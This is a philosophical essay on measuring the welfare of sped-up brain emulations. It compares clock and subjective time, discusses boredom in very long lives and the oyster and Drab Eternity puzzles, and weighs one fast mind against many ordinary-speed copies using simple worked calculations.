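In another argument that bears directly on fast minds, Bramble asks hedonists how long a moment is. The shortest time that physics allows is too short for anyone to feel anything. Suppose instead that a moment is the shortest time in which someone can feel a pleasure, say one second. If a one-minute life is divided into sixty consecutive moments, a one-second pleasure that straddles two of them counts in neither. If a new moment starts at every instant, the same pleasure counts infinitely many times.

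The shortest pleasure of a copy running at *s* = 1000 would presumably last only a millisecond, so a hedonist who added up moments of this kind would be counting in subjective time, much like someone who counts experiential frames.

The integral avoids Bramble's dilemma, however, because it treats welfare as a rate. A car has a speed at every instant and still covers a finite distance, since each short interval contributes in proportion to its length. Similarly, a pleasure that straddles a boundary contributes partly before it and partly after. But a rate has to be per unit of something, so treating welfare as a rate doesn't settle which clock to use.

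A theory that gives up welfare at a time still needs a way to measure time. Bramble allows that a hedonist could make the value of a life depend directly on the pleasures and pains in it, but the hedonist would still have to know how much pleasure the copy's life contains. In a later reply, Bramble calls remarks like "I had a good childhood" harmless metaphors. Bradley thinks this leaves little disagreement between the two sides, since Bramble agrees that a life has parts, that some affect its value more than others, and that they happen at particular times.

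### The 80-year life and its 29-day replay

Let *u* be the fraction of a life that has passed, from 0 at birth to 1 at death, and let *p*(*u*) be the level of welfare at that point. Suppose Simone lives for 80 years and a computer replays her life at a constant *s* = 1000. Her fortieth birthday then comes after 14.6 days instead of 40 years, but it is still halfway through her life. The curve *p*(*u*) is therefore the same for both lives, as are the order of events and the story. If the value of a life's shape depends only on these, it is the same for the 29-day replay as for the original.

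The two lives may still differ in total value, because few people think shape is all that matters. Suppose Simone's average level is 1, giving a sum of 80, and the good shape of her life adds 8, for a total of 88. If welfare is measured in subjective time, the replay's total is also 88. If it is measured in clock time, the replay gets only 0.08 from its moments but still gets 8 from its shape, so shape accounts for 99 per cent of its value. A clock-time theorist who began by valuing the replay at a thousandth of Simone's life would end up valuing it at about a tenth.

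She can avoid this by making the value of a life's shape grow with the life's length. If a good shape adds a tenth to the sum, the replay is worth 0.088, which is again a thousandth of 88. But then the value of the shape depends on which clock measures that length, so the disagreement about clocks applies to it too.

### Speeding up a single decade

Changing speed partway through a life changes the share of clock time that each part takes up. Suppose an emulation lives for 80 subjective years, with 60 years at welfare level 1, one very good decade at level 4, and one terrible decade at level −8. Its virtual world keeps pace with it, so its days and memories are the same at any speed. The table shows what happens if the engineers run either the good or the terrible decade at *s* = 1000 and the rest of the life at ordinary speed. The sped-up decade takes 0.01 years by the clock, or 3.65 days.

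| Decade at *s* = 1000 | Length by the clock | Sum in clock time | Sum in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 years | 60 + 40 − 80 = 20 | 20 |
| The terrible one | 70.01 years | 60 + 40 − 0.08 = 99.92 | 20 |
| The very good one | 70.01 years | 60 + 0.04 − 80 = −19.96 | 20 |

On the clock-time view, the engineers can make a mediocre life excellent, or bad on balance, without changing anything the emulation thinks or remembers. A clock-time theorist can say that this is correct, since misery that lasts four days is better than misery that lasts ten years. But the emulation would remember ten years of misery, and unlike the arcade player with false memories, it would have lived through every day it remembers.

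Now suppose the terrible decade comes last. In subjective time, it fills the final eighth of the life. In clock time, the life is good for 70 years and then terrible for less than four days, like the life of someone who has a short final illness. The good years come first in both descriptions, but a graph in subjective time shows a long decline, while a graph in clock time shows a narrow drop at the end.

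Whether a shape theorist has to choose between these graphs depends on what she thinks makes a shape good:

- **Size of the fall.** Glasgow's idea needs no clock if only the size of a gain or loss matters. The last decade is a fall from 1 to −8, a loss of 9, at any speed. But the loss would also be 9 if the bad spell lasted one minute. If every gain and loss counted equally by its size, those in between would cancel, leaving only the difference between the last level and the first. Anyone who thinks a fall is worse when the bad time after it lasts longer needs a measure of length.
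- **Lateness.** Slote's preference for later goods needs one if lateness depends on age. Suppose a good counts for 1 + *a*/80 times its ordinary value at age *a*. At 60, Simone's goods count for 1.75 times as much. Her replay is 22 days old at the same point, so by the clock the multiplier is barely above 1, and the replay never gets old enough for anything to come late. Measuring lateness as a fraction of the life removes the problem at constant speed, but not once the speed varies.
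- **The whole pattern.** John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter think that the pattern of a person's welfare over time fixes the value of her life. As Velleman quotes them, they apply this to people with the same welfare at all times of "life-spans of equal length". Simone and her replay meet that condition in subjective time and fail it in clock time.
- **Long-term projects.** Dorsey suggests that it may be valuable in itself for a project to hold a life together over a long time. A 40-year career takes the replay 14.6 days. By the clock, that is closer to his weekend than to a career.

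At *s* = 1000, the three clock days of Dorsey's weekend last more than eight subjective years, enough for someone to build a reputation and lose it. The fact that these events fit in a weekend seems a poor reason to deny that their order can matter. So if Dorsey is right about the football fan, the reason must be that a hangover isn't part of any project, not that it takes so little clock time.

A narrative view like Velleman's depends least on the choice of clock, because it holds that a bad decade can be redeemed by its connection to what follows. But how long events last is still part of the story. If a couple in a virtual world struggle through ten bad years together at *s* = 1000, less than four days pass on the server's clock. The story of their perseverance makes sense only in the time they lived through. People who think welfare depends on a life's story therefore have some reason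 to measure that part of welfare in subjective time. This reason doesn't extend to a toothache, which usually plays no part in the story.

Velleman must also account for the toothache, because he thinks that people have an interest in being well off at each moment, and that their interest in having a good life does not simply override it. Even someone who rejects summing welfare over a whole life must decide whether to measure a toothache's length in subjective or objective time.

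## Whether extra years keep their worth in a very long life

At *s* = 1000, an emulation that runs for 80 clock years lives through 80,000 subjective years. If subjective time is the right measure and lifetime welfare is the sum of welfare over time, this life contains as much welfare as a thousand equally happy human lives of 80 years. Nearly all of that welfare would come after the first 122 subjective years, the length of the longest documented human life. Human experience therefore gives little guidance about what the 5,000th year adds to a life.

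### The case for constant worth

The simplest view is that a year's worth depends only on what it contains, however many years came before it. Suppose two emulations spend an afternoon in the same virtual garden and feel equally strong pleasure. One is 30 subjective years old and the other is 79,000. The older one has had far more pleasure before, but that doesn't seem to make the afternoon any less good for it.

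The case is stronger for pain. Few people think a burn matters less for a 90-year-old than for a 20-year-old just because she has lived longer. Likewise, a burn to the older emulation's virtual hand seems exactly as bad for it as the same burn would be for the younger one.

Someone who believes in constant worth can still accept that late years often go badly. If an old mind enjoys things less, its welfare level *w* is lower in those years, which lowers the sum.

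### Boredom, or becoming someone else

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that any long enough life would become joyless. His *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title from a play about Elina Makropulos, who at 42 starts taking an elixir that stops her ageing. By 342 she finds everything joyless, refuses the next dose and dies. An emulation copied from a 42-year-old and run at *s* = 1000 would live through the same 300 years in 110 clock days.

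Williams argues that people have reason to go on living because they have categorical desires, which do not depend on the assumption that one will be alive anyway. Wanting to finish a book or raise a child is a desire of this kind. A desire for comfortable shoes is not, because it gives nobody a reason to stay alive. Williams then presents a dilemma. If a person's character stays fixed, she will eventually have done everything that someone like her finds worthwhile, and she will be bored. If her character keeps changing so that new things interest her, her later life may fulfil aims that mean nothing to her now, and then it is hard to see what she gains from it.

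The argument concerns endless life, and it gives no date by which boredom must set in. Someone could accept it and still think 80,000 years is too short for the problem to appear.

John Martin Fischer's main reply is that many pleasures are repeatable. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, mention delicious food, beautiful music, great art and sex. People tire of these if they have them constantly, but the appetite returns after a rest. A pleasure can be worth repeating even if prolonging it would spoil it. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, discusses Justin Gosling's example of someone who enjoys a faint whiff of scent but would feel sick at the thought of lingering over it. An emulation that needs a subjective year's rest between performances of a symphony could hear it 80,000 times, about once every nine clock hours. We can only guess whether it would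 still enjoy the last few thousand performances, because the human evidence covers only a few dozen.

Other replies appeal to desires that nobody could exhaust. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and also mentions love, friendship and self-improvement. These replies are less reassuring for a fast mind. If it studies the physical world, it has only 80 clock years of new observations to keep it curious for 80,000 subjective years.

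According to Burley (2009), Fischer also objects that Williams sets too high a standard by requiring that boredom be unthinkable in an immortal life. A human life can be very good despite some tedious years, and a longer one presumably can be too. A. G. Gorman reads Williams in a way that avoids this objection, but concludes that even the best version of his argument supports only a weaker claim, that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. An emulation would have better evidence than a human about whether it would enjoy a very long life. At *s* = 1000, a similar mind that started ten clock years earlier is 10,000 subjective years further into its life, and the emulation could ask it what that life is like.

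Boredom is a greater problem on the clock-time view than on the subjective-time view. Suppose an emulation runs 1,000 times faster than a human for 80 years, with welfare at level 1 for its first 1,000 subjective years and level 0 for the other 79,000. In subjective time its total is 1,000, more than 12 times the 80 that a contented human gets from 80 years. In clock time its total is only 1, because it used up its interests in a single clock year. At human speed, they would have lasted all 80 years and given it a total of 80.

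Engineers might be able to keep digital minds from tiring of a very long life. Shulman and Bostrom describe boredom and tolerance as mechanisms that reduce people's delight in repeated pleasures, and suggest that digital minds could have weaker versions. Human psychology evolved to promote reproduction rather than welfare, so tiring of something doesn't prove that more of it would be worthless.

But boredom may sometimes be an accurate response. If engineers altered Elina Makropulos so that she enjoyed hearing the same conversation for the ten-thousandth time, a hedonist would say they had solved her problem, but someone who values learning or friendship might say she had only stopped noticing it. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that radical changes to a human psyche could destroy personal identity, which is the other half of Williams's dilemma. Restoring her appetite for music after a rest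 seems a much smaller change than making her unable to tire of anything.

### The oyster and the Drab Eternity

An older puzzle concerns a mind that never tires of the simplest pleasure. In *The Nature of Existence*, the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart described an oyster-like life with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. According to Kraut's *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017), McTaggart thought that such a life, if long enough, would be better than a million years of the richest human life, and if longer still, a million times better.

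In Roger Crisp's version, reprinted in BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*, an angel offers a soul one of two lives. The soul can be Joseph Haydn, who will compose, travel and be popular until he dies at 77, or an oyster whose only experience is a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul picks Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

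On the subjective-time view, an oyster that runs fast enough can match Haydn's lifetime welfare in little clock time. Suppose Haydn's welfare averages 10 over 77 years, for a total of 770, and the oyster's averages 0.01. The oyster reaches 770 after 77,000 subjective years, which take 77 clock years at *s* = 1000 and four weeks at *s* = 1,000,000. If extra years keep their worth, a small program that feels faint pleasure could soon have a better life than Haydn's.

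Crisp notes in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Well-Being" that many people would choose a human life over an oyster's life of any length, though some accept that a long enough oyster life would be better. The blog post "Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32" defends choosing the oyster's life.

Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, gives a version without the oyster, in which one person chooses between two futures. In the Century of Ecstasy, the person lives another 100 years of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, the person lives forever, with nothing bad in life and nothing good except "muzak and potatoes". Each drab day is worth living, so if every day adds the same worth, the total eventually exceeds the century's. Parfit believes that the century would still be better for the person, and that no amount of the drab life's value could be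 as good.

Kraut considers four ways of resisting McTaggart:

- The oyster has no conception of its future, so its pleasures never add up to anything. Velleman said much the same about cows, but this would not apply to an emulation that knows it has a future and wants it.
- The oyster's pleasures stop being good for it after some number of days or years. It is hard to see why a feeling that was good on Monday should be worthless on Tuesday if it feels exactly the same.
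- Each further stretch of pleasure adds something, but less than the one before, so the total approaches a limit it never reaches.
- Some goods belong to a higher order, so a sufficient amount of them is better than any amount of the lower ones.

Kraut favours higher-order goods, and compares the oyster to a student who writes many C papers but is still a worse student than one who writes fewer papers but gets As. Philosophers often call this relation lexical superiority, because a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. In the strictest version, even the smallest amount of one thing outweighs any amount of another. Parfit quotes Cardinal Newman, who thought that extreme agony for all mankind would be less bad than one minor sin.

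Kraut says the superiority of the higher goods needs no explanation. He knows what a mildly pleasant taste and the great human goods are like, and he thinks this experience makes the judgement self-evident. But he has felt mild pleasures only for minutes or hours, and his judgement is about 80,000 years of them, a quantity he knows no better than McTaggart did. People may also imagine getting bored in the warm bath, although the oyster never does. These are reasons to trust the intuition less, but many people still have it after considering them.

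If lexical superiority is correct, running a mind faster can't make a faint pleasure worth more than a rich human life, though it could still give a composer a thousand times as much subjective time to compose.

### A chain of small steps

Larry Temkin and Gustaf Arrhenius have examined a difficulty for such views that arises when a chain of small steps connects the better life to the worse one. Suppose a life of 80 years at a level of 100 becomes 7 per cent less good per year and 15 per cent longer, which gives 92 years at 93. That looks like a good exchange, and so does the next one on the same terms. After fifty exchanges, the life lasts about 87,000 years at a level below 3. It would take about 87 clock years at *s* = 1000, and it contains little more than muzak and potatoes.

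If every exchange is an improvement, and if "better than" is transitive, then the drab life is better than the 80 splendid years. Anyone who denies this conclusion has to reject a step in the argument. Arrhenius has shown that, on fairly modest assumptions, they must also accept that somewhere in the chain there are two neighbouring levels, only 7 per cent apart, such that enough years at the upper level are better than any number of years at the lower one.

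Parfit recognised the problem. Mozart and muzak seem to be in different categories, but Haydn is not far below Mozart, other music is not far below Haydn, and so on down to muzak. He admitted that he sometimes found his own view "crazy".

Temkin describes a chain of pains within one extremely long life, from a few years of torture to a minor irritation, such as an extra mosquito bite every month, spread over a vast number of years. Each pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts several times as long, which seems worse. Yet most people think the torture is worse than the bites. Temkin takes seriously the possibility that "better than" is not transitive. This is deeply troubling, because a person could then accept one improvement after another and end up with a life worse than the one she started with.

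A defender of higher goods could say that some losses look small only when expressed as percentages. At some point in the chain, the mind can no longer follow a symphony or recognise a friend, and from then on extra years may no longer make up for the loss. This is the most promising reply, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because those abilities also fade gradually.

### A formula for diminishing worth

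Kraut's suggestion that the total approaches a limit avoids an abrupt break. Suppose that each added subjective year is worth e^(−*t*/1000) of the first, where *t* is the number of years already lived. A life of *T* years at a constant level of 1 is then worth

V(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*t*/1000) d*t* = 1000(1 − e^(−*T*/1000)).

For *T* = 80 this comes to about 77, and for *T* = 80,000 almost exactly 1,000. A thousandfold speed-up for 80 clock years therefore yields only about 13 times as much value.

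Under this formula, the oyster's total can't exceed 0.01 × 1000 = 10 however long it lives, while Haydn's is about 741. In the chain of exchanges, the first 19 improve the life and the twentieth makes it slightly worse. By then the life lasts more than a thousand years, so lengthening it adds too little to make up for the loss of quality.

But the limit only stops lives of very faint pleasure from becoming better than Haydn's. A dull life at level 0.8 would overtake his after about 2,600 subjective years, or two and a half clock years at *s* = 1000. Anyone who thinks no length of such a life could be better than Haydn's needs lexical superiority, with or without diminishing worth.

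The figure of 1,000 years sets how quickly later years lose their worth. It is also arbitrary, because no fact about minds or pleasure determines it. The table shows the results for other figures.

| Years for a year's worth to fall to 37% | Value of 80 years | Value of 80,000 years | Gain from the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 100 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 77 | 1,000 | 13 times |
| 10,000 | 80 | 9,997 | 125 times |
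| 100,000 | 80 | 55,067 | 689 times |
| No decline | 80 | 80,000 | 1,000 times |

Evidence from human lives could perhaps rule out the first row, but it can't settle the choice among the others, because nobody can judge the worth of a year finely enough to tell them apart. The 80th year is worth 92 per cent of the first if the figure is 1,000, and 99 per cent if it is 10,000.

The shape of the curve is no easier to justify. If the worth of a year fell as 1/(1 + *t*/1000), it would stay close to the earlier curve throughout a human life. But the speed-up would then yield 57 times the value instead of 13, and the total would grow without limit as the life got longer.

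Pain causes a more serious problem. If the formula applies to pain, a year of agony at the end of the 80,000 years counts for less than a billionth of a second of the same agony at the start, which is not credible. If the formula applies only to pleasure, a good life can become bad on balance even though its later days feel as good as its early ones. Suppose every year contains 2 units of pleasure and 1 of pain. The total value of the pleasure can never exceed 2,000, while the total pain grows by 1 a year. After about 1,600 subjective years the pain outweighs the pleasure, so at *s* = 1000 the emulation would be better off dying after 19 clock months.

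### Who lives the later years

Later years might count for less because the person who lives them is only loosely connected to the person who began the life. Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering a day or still wanting something one wanted before. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links. He imagined people who live so long that they might remember nothing of their distant past and have none of the aims they had then, although the chain never breaks.

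David Lewis, discussing the biblical Methuselah, supposed for simplicity that psychological connectedness runs out after 137 years. The copy would live 137 subjective years in 50 clock days. Over 80 clock years it would pass through nearly 600 such spans, which starts to look like the same number of years divided among many lives.

On Jeff McMahan's account of time-relative interests, the strength of a person's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely her mind now is connected to the mind that will have it. He uses this to explain why a newborn's death may be less bad for it than a 20-year-old's death is for her, although the newborn loses more years.

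If connection fades at the rate in the formula, *t* should be the gap between now and the later year, not the mind's age. A 30-year-old emulation then has a stake of about 1,000 units in the rest of its life at level 1. At age 50,000 it has the same stake in what remains, because the years just ahead are as close to it as the years just ahead were at 30. The pain of a burn in year 79,000 also counts in full for the emulation that feels it. Measuring *t* this way avoids the worst result of diminishing worth, but it determines only what the emulation should want for itself now. It doesn't make the later years any less good when they come.

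Suppose the 30-year-old has to choose between 100 more years at level 10 and 79,970 more at level 1. Simply adding up the welfare gives 1,000 for the short future and 79,970 for the long one. But the 30-year-old's present stake is about 952 in the short future and 1,000 in the long one, so the choice is close. If connection fades twice as fast, the stakes are 906 and 500, and it should take the short future. The answer depends on how fast connection fades, which an emulation could partly measure by checking how much it remembers and which of its aims have survived.

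As a mind loses its connection to its earlier self, Shulman and Bostrom's point that the benefits of speed go to an existing mind also weakens. If the mind in year 50,000 has almost nothing in common with the one that paid for the hardware, the benefits go to what is nearly a new mind. Similarly, a contract that binds the emulation for 50,000 years would look more like one that binds someone else.

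An emulation could slow the fading by keeping perfect records of its life, but that may conflict with one way to relieve boredom. 1000-Word Philosophy mentions the suggestion that immortal people could recover old desires by forgetting that they had satisfied them. An emulation that erased a favourite novel from its memory every 500 years could read it 160 times as if it were new. Each erasure would also remove some of what connected the emulation to its earlier self. If it erased its friendships in the same way, little of the person who wanted the long life would remain.

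## One fast mind or many copies at ordinary speed

A computer that can run one emulation at *s* = 1000 for 80 clock years could instead run a thousand copies of it at *s* = 1 for the same 80 years. Either way, it does the same amount of computing and simulates 80,000 years of mental life. The fast mind lives all of those years, while each copy lives 80. If the lives are good, the clock-time view favours the copies, because a thousand minds have a thousand times as much pleasant clock time as one. On the subjective-time view, the amounts of experience are equal, so the choice depends on how welfare adds up across separate lives and on whether speed and copies really require the same resources.

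### What speed costs

The idea that one fast mind costs the same to run as many copies at ordinary speed comes mainly from the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a society of brain emulations, or "ems". He thinks the cost of running an em is probably proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed or less to at least a million times human speed. His reason is that a brain consists of a vast number of slow parts working at once, and electronic parts are far faster.

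The book's chapter *Scales* estimates the maximum speed of an emulation. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch in about one and a half trillionths of a second. If working out whether a neuron fires took 10,000 of those switches in sequence, the calculation would take 15 billionths of a second, and the emulation could run about a million times faster than a brain. Energy and cooling might make the fastest circuits too expensive, which would lower the maximum speed.

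Hanson says on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that beyond the limit each further 1 per cent of speed adds more than 1 per cent to the cost, and that this premium grows without bound near a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. At those speeds, copies would be a cheaper way to buy subjective time.

Copies may also be cheaper at lower speeds, because each copy can run on its own machine. To speed up one mind by adding processors, engineers have to divide every moment of its brain activity among them. If a share *q* of the work has to happen in sequence, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of only

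1/(*q* + (1 − *q*)/*n*).

Adding processors speeds up only the parts of a mind's work that can be done in parallel, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If 0.1 per cent of the work is sequential, a thousand processors make the mind about 500 times faster, while the same processors could run a thousand copies at ordinary speed. Engineers could use faster processors instead of more of them, but processors generally use more energy per step when they run faster.

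Signals also have to cross the machine in time. At *s* = 1000, a simulated millisecond lasts a microsecond, in which a signal at half the speed of light travels 150 metres. At *s* = 1,000,000, it travels 15 centimetres. If every part of the simulated brain had to exchange signals once per simulated millisecond at that speed, the hardware would have to fit in a space about the size of a human head and shed all its heat from there. A million copies at ordinary speed would need as much computation, but they could be spread over several continents.

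Energy may give slow minds a larger advantage. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) reviews the physical limits on very large computers, including Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit of information releases at least a small amount of heat. Reversible computers avoid most of this loss by erasing almost nothing. One way to build them is to change the voltages in a circuit gradually, and *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* explains that slower changes lose less energy. But according to *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017), cutting the energy per operation by a factor of *F* slows the devices by at least *F*, so the same output needs at least *F* times as many devices.

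Suppose energy per computing step is proportional to device speed. A thousand copies, each on its own slow devices, would then use a thousandth of the fast mind's energy. The fast mind's energy supply could run a million copies, which would live through 80 million subjective years instead of 80,000, but they would need a million sets of devices instead of one. So the two options provide equal subjective time when computing steps are scarce, while copies provide more when energy is scarce and hardware is cheap.

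Slowing down stops saving energy at some point, because circuits also leak. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) treats the energy lost per cycle as the sum of switching losses and leakage losses. If a step takes time *t*, a simple version of this is

E = *a*/*t* + *b*·*t*,

where the constants *a* and *b* depend on the circuit. The total is lowest at *t* = √(*a*/*b*), and a mind that runs on slower steps than that wastes energy.

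Memory also makes very slow minds expensive. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that doubling an emulation's speed doubles its computing cost but leaves its memory cost the same, so below a certain speed, memory accounts for almost all the cost. Hanson's middle estimate is that the two costs are equal at a ten-billionth of human speed. If he is right, memory hardly affects the choice between one fast mind and a thousand copies, because storing a copy adds almost nothing to the cost of running it at *s* = 1.

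### Adding up welfare across lives

Suppose the two options cost the same and every year is worth living, with a constant welfare level of 1. Suppose also that later years are worth as much as earlier ones, which some people deny for very long lives.

The simplest rule adds up everyone's lifetime welfare. If welfare is counted per unit of subjective time, each of the 1,000 copies has a life worth 80 and the fast mind has a life worth 80,000, so the two options tie at 80,000. If it is counted per unit of clock time, the copies still total 80,000, but the fast mind's life is worth 80.

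Some philosophers reject this rule because it implies that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. One alternative subtracts a fixed amount, called the critical level, from the welfare of each new life. If the critical level is 20 units, each copy adds 80 − 20 = 60, for a total of 60,000. The fast mind has only one life, so the level is subtracted once, and it adds 80,000 − 20 = 79,980 if its welfare is counted in subjective time.

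Another rule gives priority to the worse off, so a benefit counts for more when the person who gets it has less. One simple version takes the square root of each person's lifetime welfare before adding. The first 80 units then add 8.9 to the total, while the last 80 of the fast mind's 80,000 units add only 0.14. The copies' total is 1,000 × √80, or about 8,944, and the fast mind's is √80,000, or about 283.

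| Rule | 1,000 copies, on either clock | One fast mind, subjective time | One fast mind, clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple total | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80 |
| Critical level of 20 units per life | 60,000 | 79,980 | 60 |
| Square-root priority to the worse off | 8,944 | 283 | 8.9 |

If welfare is measured in clock time, the fast mind is no better than a single copy, and the copies together are a thousand times better whichever rule one uses. People who measure welfare in subjective time could prefer either option, depending on how they compare populations.

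The critical level favours the fast mind only if it applies to whole lives. A theorist could instead set it at a quarter of a unit per subjective year, which also comes to 20 units over 80 years. Both options would then total 60,000. Human lives are roughly similar in length, so nobody has had to choose between these versions for people, but for the fast mind they differ by nearly 20,000 units.

This choice matters more when lives are short. Shulman and Bostrom expect that companies might often delete obsolete digital minds and immediately replace them with copies of the latest version. Suppose the computer ran 80,000 pleasant lives in turn, each lasting only a year. With a critical level of 20 units per life, the total would be 80,000 × (1 − 20), or about minus 1.5 million, although every year is as good as before. A critical-level theorist might reply that a copy of a 40-year-old starts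 with 40 years of memories, so its life is longer than one year. But then she needs to say whether those years count towards the copy's welfare as well as the original's.

Shulman and Bostrom also point out that if death is bad in itself, and not only because of the years it takes away, frequent replacement adds more of that badness per year of life. The same applies to the choice between copies and speed. If each death subtracts 5 units, apart from any lost years, the total falls to 75,000 for the thousand copies and 79,995 for the fast mind.

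The square-root rule has the opposite fault. It ranks a thousand copies above one fast mind because they spread the same welfare over more lives, and it would favour spreading that welfare even further. If the computer ran 29.2 million copies for one day each, the rule would give a total of about 1.5 million, compared with 8,944 for a thousand copies that live for 80 years. People who care about the worse off want to help those who exist anyway, and few of them want to create more worse-off people with less welfare each.

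Priority used in that way still counts against concentrating speed in one mind. Suppose a thousand emulations are running at *s* = 1 and the available computing doubles. Running all of them at *s* = 2 gives each 160 subjective years. Giving all the extra computing to one emulation lets it run at *s* = 1001 and live 80,080 subjective years, while the other 999 get 80 each. Total subjective time is 160,000 years either way, but adding up the square roots of each emulation's years gives about 12,649 for the even split and 9,218 for the uneven one. The extra years benefit the favoured emulation as much as they would benefit any other, but its claim to them is weaker because it already has so many.

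On the clock-time view, the donor should not speed anyone up, and if the lives are good, should run more minds at slower speeds. This is the slow-running objection again, and the cost of memory limits how far the donor can go. By Hanson's middle estimate, if minds were slowed until memory made up half their cost, the computing that runs a thousand minds at *s* = 1 could run about 5 trillion. Each would live through a quarter of a second in 80 clock years, and if its pleasure stayed at level 1, it would count for 80 units on the clock-time view.

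### Speed as a benefit to someone who already exists

Adding up welfare as above assumes that creating a new life can make the world better. Many people doubt this, and Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." Philosophers call such views person-affecting. Shulman and Bostrom's point that speed can benefit a mind that already exists matters most on these views.

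Suppose one emulation runs at *s* = 1, and its owner can afford 999 times as much additional computing. She can speed it up to *s* = 1000 or make 999 copies. If welfare is measured over subjective time, either option adds 79,920 units over 80 clock years. On a strict person-affecting view, however, the copies' welfare gives her no reason to create them, so she has reason only to speed up the original. If welfare is measured over clock time, speeding up the emulation adds none, so the strict view gives her no reason to do either.

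Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict view, since it implies that nobody has a reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A milder version gives new people's welfare some weight, but less than existing people's. If the owner gives it a tenth of the weight, the copies are worth 7,992 to her. Speeding up one mind is still ten times better if welfare is measured in subjective time, but the copies are now better if it is measured in clock time.

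Other philosophers hold an asymmetric view, on which people have strong reasons not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the emulation and all its copies will spend the 80 years at level −1 instead of 1. On this view, the expected harm from making the copies is 0.1 × 79,920, or 7,992, and their possible happiness doesn't count in favour of making them. Speeding up the existing emulation carries the same risk, but its possible happiness counts because it already exists. Measured in subjective time, the expected gain is 0.8 × 79,920, or 63,936. Someone who measures welfare in clock time would expect no gain or loss from the extra speed.

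All of this assumes that each copy is a new person. In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or a further instance of the person it was copied from. If it is a further instance, making 999 copies also benefits someone who already exists, so speeding up one mind loses that advantage over copying.

Treating the thousand copies as one person with 80,000 units of welfare would also change the table. The critical level would be subtracted only once, leaving 79,980, the same as for the fast mind. The square-root total would fall to 283, because the square root would be applied once to the combined welfare. But it is hard to believe that the copies are one person in the sense that matters for priority. A copy that had a wretched life would get no comfort from the happy lives of the other 999, which it would not remember and might not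 know about. Once the copies have had different experiences, it seems much more sensible to treat them as separate people.

### Identical copies

Even if the copies are separate people, their experiences might not all count. Suppose the engineers run a thousand copies in step, in identical virtual gardens, so that every copy has the same thought at the same moment for 80 years. Some people think the extra copies add nothing to a single run, much as reprinting a novel adds nothing to its story. If they are right, the copies' simple total is 80 rather than 80,000. The fast mind would then be a thousand times better if welfare is measured in subjective time, and equally good if it is measured in clock time.

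This view is harder to accept when the copies are in pain. It implies that if a thousand identical copies were in agony and an engineer could stop only 999, stopping them would do no good. An engineer who believed this might not bother to stop them.

On this view, tiny differences also matter a great deal. If one copy sees a leaf fall a moment later than the others do, its experience differs from theirs and starts to count separately. Copies that met different people would differ almost at once. If a thousand copies stayed identical for their first year and then diverged, the total would be 1 + 1,000 × 79 = 79,001. Counting duplicates once therefore matters mainly for copies whose worlds the engineers keep exactly alike.

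A fast mind can have duplicate experiences too. Suppose engineers reset it every subjective night, so that it lives through the same pleasant day 29.2 million times. Someone who counts identical copies once, because there is only one kind of experience, should say that this mind gains one day's welfare in 80 clock years. If they count each repeated day instead, they have to explain why duplicates count when they happen one after another but not side by side. The copies run on a thousand separate machines, so they are no less distinct than the days. Counting every copy is therefore more consistent for anyone who thinks a steady pain gets worse the longer it lasts.

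### How recent forecasts treat speed

Employers might choose speed or copies for reasons that have little to do with welfare. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that one very fast em might write all of a large software project, or fill the top thousand management jobs in a big organisation, because it would not need to coordinate with anyone. He expects ems that often talk to humans to run at close to human speed. Copies have advantages too, since one em doing two jobs would probably be less suited to each than a specialist and would lose time switching between them.

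Recent forecasts mostly omit speed or treat it implicitly. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers and forecasters. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Assuming that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040, participants estimated how long it would then take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A few participants expected much slower growth, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

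The survey defined welfare capacity as the capacity to be benefited or harmed, but did not specify whether to measure it over objective or experienced time. One reason participants gave for expecting fast growth was that a digital mind could have many more experiences than a human per unit of objective time. A reason they gave for expecting less was that welfare might depend on objective rather than experienced duration. The median of five years for a billion humans therefore combines answers from people who may have been measuring different things.

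The question also asked about capacity "at a given time", and a participant noted that this could mean either the capacity at that moment or the total up to then. On the first reading, speed may not matter even to someone who measures welfare in subjective time, because running a mind faster doesn't change how good or bad it can feel at a moment.

Another participant calculated that a trillion digital minds would need about 10^27 operations per second, if each used 10^15, a common estimate for a human brain. That figure is for minds running at *s* = 1. The same hardware could instead run a billion minds at *s* = 1000. Their total welfare per clock year would be the same on the subjective-time view and a thousandth as much on the clock-time view.

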